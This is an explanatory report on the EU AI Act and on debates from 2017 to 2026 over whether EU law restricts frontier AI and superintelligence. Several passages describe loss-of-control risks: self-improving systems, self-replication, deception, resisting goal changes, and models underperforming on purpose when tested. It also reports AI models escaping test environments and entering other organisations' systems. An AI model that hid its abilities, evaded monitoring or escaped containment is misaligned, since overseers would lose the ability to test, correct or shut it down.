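# The European Union's debates on restricting high-risk and frontier AI, and whether they extend to superintelligence

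## What the AI Act restricts and what superintelligence means

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act bans some uses of AI, allows others only under strict requirements, and places separate duties on the developers of the most capable models. Some politicians, scientists and campaigners want governments to go further and ban or slow work on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Europeans disagree about whether existing law covers such a system and whether the EU should write new rules for it.

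The Act does not mention superintelligence. The word is absent from the 70 definitions in Article 3 and the ten prohibitions in Article 5, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the threshold for that class rises as models improve. Being in the class brings duties to assess and reduce risk but does not make a model illegal.

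### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can each amend a proposal, which becomes law only when both have adopted the same text. For the AI Act this took about three years. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators for the two reached a deal in December 2023, and both had formally approved it by 21 May 2024.

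The first large amendment passed much faster. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, as it is now known, chiefly to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and asked for a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. Members also wanted companies to start marking AI-generated content by 2 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with the Council kept the ban but moved the marking date to 2 December. Parliament approved the result on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images*, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law firm Garrigues noted how late the amendment was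 published. The amended rules took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most of the Act.

So the EU can add a prohibition to the Act within about eight months when its institutions agree on one, which matters to anyone who wants it to prohibit superintelligence. A new prohibition must go through the full legislative procedure, because the Commission cannot change the list of prohibitions on its own. It can change certain other parts of the Act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two examples, the list of high-risk uses and the threshold for the most capable models.

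The Council of Europe, which is often confused with the EU, is a separate human-rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and Turkey. It takes no part in making EU law, so a resolution on AI by its assembly does not change the AI Act.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 holds the Act's outright bans. In shortened form, companies and public bodies may not market or use AI to:

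- manipulate or deceive people, or influence them below the level of consciousness, so that they make decisions likely to cause significant harm;
- exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the same kind of result;
- create realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented;
- create child sexual abuse material;
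- score people on their social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras;
- infer emotions at work or in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons;
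- sort individuals by biometric data in order to deduce their race, politics, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside a few exceptions such as the search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat.

The bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material were added in 2026 and have applied only since 2 December. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

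Everything on the list is something that a person or organisation does to other people with AI, regardless of how capable the system is in general. For example, a crude program that scores citizens on their behaviour can be illegal, while a far more capable one that proves theorems is not.

The two newest bans are a partial exception, because they depend partly on what a system can do. A provider breaks them by marketing a system meant for such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make the images a foreseeable and repeatable result. That is closer to a rule about dangerous capability than anything Article 5 contained before, though it still concerns one narrow kind of output. Lawmakers also aimed the ban at marketing and use, not development. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the European Union's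 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, they wrote that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate such material.

### High-risk systems and transparency duties

High-risk systems are legal, but only under strict conditions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. A typical example is software that performs a safety function in a medical device. The second concerns the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border management and justice.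 A tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment.

Before marketing a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management, keep logs, control data quality and make human oversight possible. A system listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a human has already finished, unless it profiles people.

Whether a system falls into this category depends largely on what the Act calls its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If two companies sold identical software, one for ranking job applicants and the other for recommending films, only the first would have a high-risk system. This approach suits products with a fixed function but is harder to apply to a system that can do nearly anything a user asks.

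A third group of rules, in Article 50, requires honesty with the public. Providers of chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deep fake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) must label it as AI-generated. Other AI systems face no requirements under the Act. When the Commission proposed it, these were estimated to make up 85% of all AI systems.

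### General-purpose models

All the categories above apply to AI *systems*, which are finished products that people can use. A *model* is the trained component inside a system, and it becomes a system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. The Commission's original design had little to do with models. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the framework was built around the context of use, and lawmakers added a parallel regime when large models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

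The parallel regime has two levels. The lower level covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Large language models are the standard example. The upper level covers models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities.

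High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore moves with the most advanced models and is not tied to a specific task or level of intelligence. The European Commission likewise describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given moment, or from others with an equivalent impact. Because the law classifies these models by capability, a developer cannot avoid this classification by declaring a harmless purpose. The developer's duties include notifying the Commission and assessing and mitigating the risks.

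### Superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and frontier AI

None of these three terms has a definition in Article 3. They come from research and public debate, and people use them loosely.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual work. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than that. The distinction is often blurred. In a 2024 article, the Law Society of Ireland described AGI as AI that "near-perfectly emulates or surpasses" human intelligence, which would cover both. It also warned that the Act as written might not account for such a development. This brief remark in a general guide for lawyers carries little weight as legal analysis, but the worry is common.

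*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. AGI and superintelligence are measured against people, so whether a system reaches either level does not depend on what its competitors can do. The Act's closest category to frontier AI is models with systemic risk, which can also include models that have fallen behind the leaders.

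Most calls to restrain superintelligence rest on the fear of *loss of control*, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Article 3 does not define loss of control either, but its definition of systemic risk could cover it, because that definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety and to society as a whole.

In EU law, "high-risk" and "frontier" are independent ideas, but they are easy to confuse because both sound like the top of one scale of danger. The Commission's summary of the Act adds to the confusion by presenting four levels of risk for AI systems (unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or none) without placing general-purpose models in any of them. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it is small and ten years old. Power alone does not make a model a high-risk system. If a company builds a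 recruitment tool on the world's most powerful model, the tool is high-risk, and the model's developer keeps its own duties for the model.

The delay to the EU's AI rules reported in 2026 was almost entirely for high-risk systems. Frontier developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. A reader who confused the two sets of rules could easily have concluded from the news that frontier developers had also been given more time.

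### When the rules apply

The Act applies in stages. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to the dates below because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions; definitions; duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, including models with systemic risk |
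| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the prohibitions; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems marketed before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models marketed before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment tools |
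| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices |

Duties under the AI Act can apply long before they can be enforced. The European Commission acknowledged in a review of the prohibitions that the original ones had been law for 18 months before the rules for enforcing them applied. For the most capable models, the gap was a year, which the Commission describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* as a period of technical talks with developers. It plans to continue those talks now that it can also impose fines and order a model off the market. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties for them take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

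### The positions in the debate

Four positions on superintelligence recur in the European debate. Some argue that the Act already covers the most capable models, so the EU should concentrate on applying it. Others want the EU to ban superintelligence explicitly, as it has banned social scoring. A third group favors an international agreement, since a rule that binds only the European market may not stop a system being developed elsewhere. A fourth group opposes any EU legislation against superintelligence, and many in it want the existing rules loosened.

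## How EU bodies treated superhuman AI before the AI Act was adopted, 2017 to 2024

The arguments behind these positions go back to texts that EU bodies wrote between 2017 and 2024, before the AI Act was adopted. The European Parliament, an advisory committee, a Commission expert group and finally the Act's negotiators each had to decide what to do about machines that might surpass human intelligence. None of them formally proposed to ban or pause developing them. The closest any of them came was a principle against uncontrollable AI, which a member of the expert group says he helped draft but which did not appear in the published guidelines.

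### Parliament's robotics resolution and the EESC opinion

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee took up robots in 2015. Its rapporteur (the member who drafts a text and steers it through), the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, was mainly concerned with who should pay when a robot causes damage. But in the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), she also included a recital warning that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare for this, they might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

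The committee cut most of this. The recital in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, mentioned only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament adopted the same wording three weeks later in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

Members also cut Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" and a phrase about robots one day becoming self-aware, so they seem to have disliked both hopeful and alarming speculation. The final resolution was less alarming than her draft but slightly more demanding on this subject, because members added two requests. They wanted a guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and they asked for research into the possible long-term risks of AI, where Delvaux had asked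 for research with results that could be checked in the short term.

The resolution set no limit on development. Members wrote that rules on robotics "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development", and they chose to begin with civil liability and proceed gradually. The closest they came to a precaution was asking for "appropriate safety evaluations" before products moved from research to the market.

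The resolution also had little legal force, although members adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Parliament can only ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission may decline if it gives reasons, as the law firm Dentons noted at the time. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported one reply to the request, on liability, which was that existing laws such as the Machinery Directive already applied to robots. Parliament had not asked for a law on machines more intelligent than people, so the Commission did not have to decide whether to propose one.

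The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, addressed superintelligence more directly. Its opinion on AI, adopted on 31 May 2017, named superintelligence as one of 11 areas of concern, according to the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the *Artificial Intelligence* press release, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which people keep control over machines at all times.

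Muller said that people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI, as well as keep technical control of it. City AM's *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* quoted her as saying that this includes deciding whether to accept AI that "may jeopardise our safety, privacy or autonomy". This principle would allow people to reject a technology altogether, but the committee did not propose rejecting superintelligence, and its opinions are not binding.

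### The expert group's missing red lines

In June 2018 the Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, first to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policies and investments. One member was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He had called for ethical and legal constraints on AI in a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017, which he later expanded into *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

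Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. In an opinion article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, Metzinger wrote that their list covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control.

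*No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members and gives a slightly different list: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. It does not include uncontrollable AI. The two lists are compatible, since both may be selections from a longer one. But the claim that the group once had a red line on uncontrollable AI rests on Metzinger's account. He described the line as a limit on using such AI, so it might not have stopped a company from building it.

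The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* on 18 December 2018. The chapter on dangers used the term "critical concerns", which is softer than red lines, and covered identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. A fifth heading, "Potential longer-term concerns", came with a warning that this part had proved "highly controversial" and that the group's members had not agreed on it.

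Under that heading they gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The third is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could then build another. In a footnote, the members warned that the system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals would stay the same through each round of improvement.

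The members thought the probability of such scenarios might be very low and the harm very high. They recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty, and said that research on self-improving AI should respect safety conditions and the ethics of risk. They did not recommend a ban or a pause. Any stricter principle that Metzinger and Bergmann may have drafted had already been dropped by this stage.

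The group softened the text again before it published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The last part still lists critical concerns, including covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The final text omits the explanation of how a self-improving system might escape its designers' intentions. Superintelligence appears only in a footnote, which records that some members saw it as a possible long-term risk and many others thought this unrealistic. The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear, as Klöver and Fanta reported.

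Metzinger blamed industry. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and three from lobbying associations. Only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, similarly told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

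Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the cuts to the passage on long-term risks. According to the same article, two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave if those concerns stayed in. More than 500 people had commented on the draft, and Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, called whether to include artificial general intelligence the "most blatant example" of their conflicting views. The group's experts were divided on it too. Metzinger himself considered the long-term scenarios very unlikely and argued only that the group should not ignore them.

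Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", in extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He complained that they ignored long-term risks and concluded that only the next Commission could now draw convincing red lines. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Two years later, Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Huawei, Google and other companies were making friendly offers to philosophers in order to use them for "ethics washing".

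The guidelines were voluntary, so keeping the red lines would not have made anything illegal. Their main practical product was a self-assessment checklist for developers, which the group finished in July 2020 after a trial with companies and other organisations, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The AI Act later turned several of the ideas into binding law, including those on social scoring, facial recognition and covert AI. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military systems. None of the Act's prohibitions corresponds to the red line on uncontrollable AI that Metzinger remembered.

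### The Commission's proposal and its critics

In a February 2020 White Paper, the Commission set out plans for legislation that would require AI systems to be checked before sale, but only in sectors and uses it considered high-risk. Metzinger and another member of the expert group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, replied in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They praised the checks before sale as the strongest idea in the document but attacked the division into high-risk and low-risk sectors. They argued that applications "drift" from one field to another, so a system that nobody had flagged as high-risk could enter Europe freely and do harm somewhere unexpected. They also complained that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the expert group's final results.

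The two ethicists' objection applies especially to general-purpose models, which have no fixed field, but they did not mention such models or superintelligence. They wanted finer distinctions of risk and a binding commitment on autonomous weapons.

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. It dropped the strict division by sector but still sorted AI by what people use it for. The proposal prohibited four groups of practices (manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and live biometric identification) and listed high-risk uses. It had no tier for general-purpose models, so the developer of even the most capable model in the world would have had no duties under the proposal until someone gave the model a regulated use.

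Few people in Brussels objected to that gap at the time. The European Parliament's *Draft Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) shows one reason. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote it for a special committee seven months after the proposal. He listed general AI and "artificial superintelligence" among "hypothetical concepts" behind many fears of AI, and said there were significant doubts about whether anyone could build them. He argued that the EU did not need to rewrite its laws "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over", and needed to regulate only the very small number of uses that were risky.

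Voss based this partly on a claim that AI could solve only narrow tasks such as playing chess or recognising faces. The claim was already out of date, because in 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple computer code. His main concern was economic. He wrote that the technology race had become "a fight for survival for the EU", which risked becoming a digital colony of China and the United States, whereas Delvaux had written about the survival of the species. His text was one member's draft for a non-binding report, so it cannot be taken as the view of the whole Parliament, but he later helped negotiate the AI Act.

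National governments were the first to notice the gap. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers in the Council adopted a position that would extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems and leave the Commission to work out the details later.

### The pause letter and Parliament's reply

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree to a pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter was the first widely noticed demand for a pause that reached the people writing the AI Act.

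Twelve members of the European Parliament answered in April with "a call to action on very powerful AI". They came from groups ranging from the Greens to the nationalist right. Among them were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act. Voss also signed, less than two years after describing superintelligence as hypothetical.

The twelve accepted the letter's "core message" that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They shared "some of the concerns" and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which ones. They wrote that their own bill, the AI Act, was "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases", and that the EU now needed a further set of rules for powerful general-purpose AI.

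They promised rules within the Act for foundation models, then the term for general-purpose models, but did not ask for the moratorium. They asked von der Leyen and President Biden to hold a world summit on controlling very powerful AI, and asked companies to keep control of the systems they were building. They also urged other countries, including non-democratic ones, to "exercise restraint and responsibility".

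The members gave no reason for passing over the pause, but timing would have been a serious obstacle even for someone who favored it. The EU had no law under which it could order laboratories to stop training models, and passing one takes longer than the six-month pause the letter called for. Even the fast-moving Omnibus of 2025 and 2026 took more than seven months. The members could, however, add a chapter to the unfinished AI bill already before them.

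Parliament kept the promise on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its press release, *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, which the Bulgarian business association BIA copied on its website, describes the new duties. Developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database before releasing them on the EU market. Developers whose models generate text or images would also have to add safeguards against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

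In the same vote, members added predictive policing, emotion recognition in several settings and the scraping of faces from the internet to the list of prohibitions, and tightened the limits on biometric identification. None of these restrictions depended on how capable an AI system was. Parliament also added an exemption for research. Benifei said that while technology companies were "sounding the alarm over their own creations", Europe had proposed "a concrete response" to the risks. The members who led the work saw binding duties on developers as the answer to calls for a pause.

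### Extinction risk and the fight over foundation models

While Parliament and the Council began to negotiate, the Commission also wanted an agreement that Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules* described as a "global deal for AI". MEPs debated that aim with the Commission on 13 July.

Von der Leyen went further in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023. She read out a sentence that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed in May, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because she was head of the Commission, this gave the idea a standing it had never had in the expert group, whose members had relegated superintelligence to a footnote four years earlier.

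Her proposals were much milder than the quotation. She asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and suggested an international panel of scientists to advise governments on AI, similar to the one on climate change. She also announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to European AI start-ups to train their models. The speech is good evidence that the Commission took extreme risks seriously enough to mention them. It is weak evidence that the Commission wanted to restrain development, since she was offering start-ups more computing power.

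By October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy turned against it and circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish standard descriptions of what each model could do and where it failed, and would at first face no penalties for breaking a code.

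The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. The Commission's 2021 proposal followed the same logic. The governments also had an industrial motive. France and Germany each had a promising young AI developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, and feared that new rules would burden such companies more than their far richer American competitors.

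Parliament's negotiators refused to accept codes without legal force. They mainly argued that a small company building a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model to fix a fault, so placing duties only on applications would burden the companies least able to meet them. This is a strong argument for regulating models, whether or not superintelligence is possible. The three governments also had a fair point, since nobody had yet tested rules for foundation models in practice. By this stage, the dispute had moved far from the pause letter. The two sides disagreed over whether developers of the most powerful models should have any binding duties, and neither was proposing to stop or slow the development of those models.

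The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament won binding duties, which the Commission could enforce. The governments limited the more demanding duties to models with systemic risk, whereas Parliament's June text had applied its risk duties to foundation models generally. The deal also kept codes but changed their role, so that a developer could follow a code of practice to show that it was meeting its legal duties.

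France kept pressing for changes into the new year, but ambassadors from all 27 countries endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. None of the three institutions' opening positions had included a ban on superintelligence or a power to pause its development, so there was no such clause to negotiate over. The concern that had divided the expert group reappeared in the recitals, where legislators listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that developers should consider.

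## The view that the AI Act already covers the most capable models

The Commission now argues that the AI Act is strong enough for even the most capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

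This position depends on Article 55 of the Act, Recital 110, which gives examples of the risks Article 55 covers, and a voluntary Code of Practice that shows developers how to comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise not to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. This is the closest EU rules come to restricting the development of superintelligence, but each company decides for itself when its model's risks are unacceptable.

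### The case for relying on the Act

On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) quotes these remarks from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an October AFP article in Digital Journal, reports the EU's argument that the law is powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines and even bans.

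These officials were talking about existing models, but their argument extends to superintelligence. The Act's top class of models has no upper limit on capability, and developers in that class must deal with whatever systemic risks their models create. A model that can plan a cyberattack therefore needs stronger safeguards than one that cannot, and a model that people might be unable to shut down needs stronger ones still. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer should not release the model, and if it does, the Commission can order the model off the market. On this reading, selling an uncontrollable superintelligence in the EU would already be illegal.

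This approach has advantages over a ban. Legislators do not have to define superintelligence or agree on a test for it. The duties also apply to dangerous models well below that level, which a ban on superintelligence would not cover. And the duties are already law, whereas Parliament and the Council would need at least months to pass a new prohibition.

The Commission also cites its power to update parts of the Act without new legislation. In a reply that the EESC published in December 2025, it wrote that rules for a fast-moving technology must be "flexible and future-proof". It took a similar position on cybersecurity in May 2026, when members of Parliament doubted that EU rules could cope with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, the Commission official Despina Spanou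 said of the existing framework, "We now need to implement it properly and clarify certain aspects."

Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, called loss of control a real threat at an event described in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, but he does not want to ban research. He told Soares that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can already obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require safeguards and recall dangerous models from the EU market. He thinks the office lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

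### The four duties in Article 55

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* briefly states four more duties for models with systemic risk. Most of the detail on these duties is in the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission.

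A developer must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that developers should do this especially before the first release, and that the company's own staff or independent outsiders may do the testing.

The Code is stricter and requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or unless they have searched and found nobody suitable. Testers should be able to examine the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must also try to stop the model from hiding its abilities, for example by performing badly on purpose when it detects a test.

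That last requirement would be hardest to meet with a superintelligent model, which might be better at hiding things than its testers are at finding them. The Code acknowledges that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The legal duty to evaluate models stays the same as they improve, but developers can only fulfil it as well as the available methods allow.

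The second duty is the broadest. Developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. *Article 55* sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable and does not require a developer to stop if it cannot reduce a risk.

The third duty is to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code, a signatory has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the developer's secure storage, 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so no deadline applies to an incident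 it overlooks.

The AI Office therefore depends heavily on companies to report incidents themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not submitted the report that the Act required.

The last duty is to protect the model and the equipment it runs on from theft and intrusion. Under the Code, the defences must at least withstand a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories must also guard against insiders, who under the Code can include AI models as well as disgruntled employees. A developer must therefore isolate its model to make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. The security duty ends when the developer makes the model's parameters (the numbers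 that training produces) available for anyone to download. A recall could do little after that, because copies would be beyond the developer's reach.

The AI Office's first formal questions to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described these questions.

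### The dangers named in Recital 110

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives developers examples of systemic risk. It begins with fairly conventional dangers, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and also mentions weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation.

Parts of the list come close to the fears about superintelligence. It includes problems of control, problems of alignment with human intent (whether a model does what people want), and models that make copies of themselves. A model that copied itself onto computers its developer does not run would be hard to shut down. The list also includes models "training other models", which could lead to the repeated self-improvement that the expert group warned about in its 2018 draft.

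The recital also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence them. This supports the Commission's argument that more powerful models carry heavier obligations. A developer would struggle to argue that legislators had not considered AI escaping human control.

A recital, however, imposes no duties of its own and only helps courts and regulators interpret the articles. This recital's wording on control is also cautious, noting only that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to" such risks. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", far smaller than the extinction that von der Leyen mentioned in her 2023 speech. A larger disaster would still count, because the recital's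 list is open-ended and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole. But the recital contains no instructions on what to do about a model that might escape control.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

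The process in Samwald and colleagues' chapter starts with a written plan called a Safety and Security Framework. The developer explains in the plan how it will assess risks, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and when it expects to reach the next level of danger. It must complete the plan within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the top class, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

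Next the developer identifies the risks. It has to consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more severe;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

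The chapter defines loss of control in the usual way, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. The list covers almost everything that campaigners fear from superintelligence, but it also applies to models that are not smarter than people. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control even if they find the idea far-fetched.

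The developer then works out how each harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a grade such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code requires a full assessment before release and again if something important changes. Lighter checks are enough during training, at points the developer has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation.

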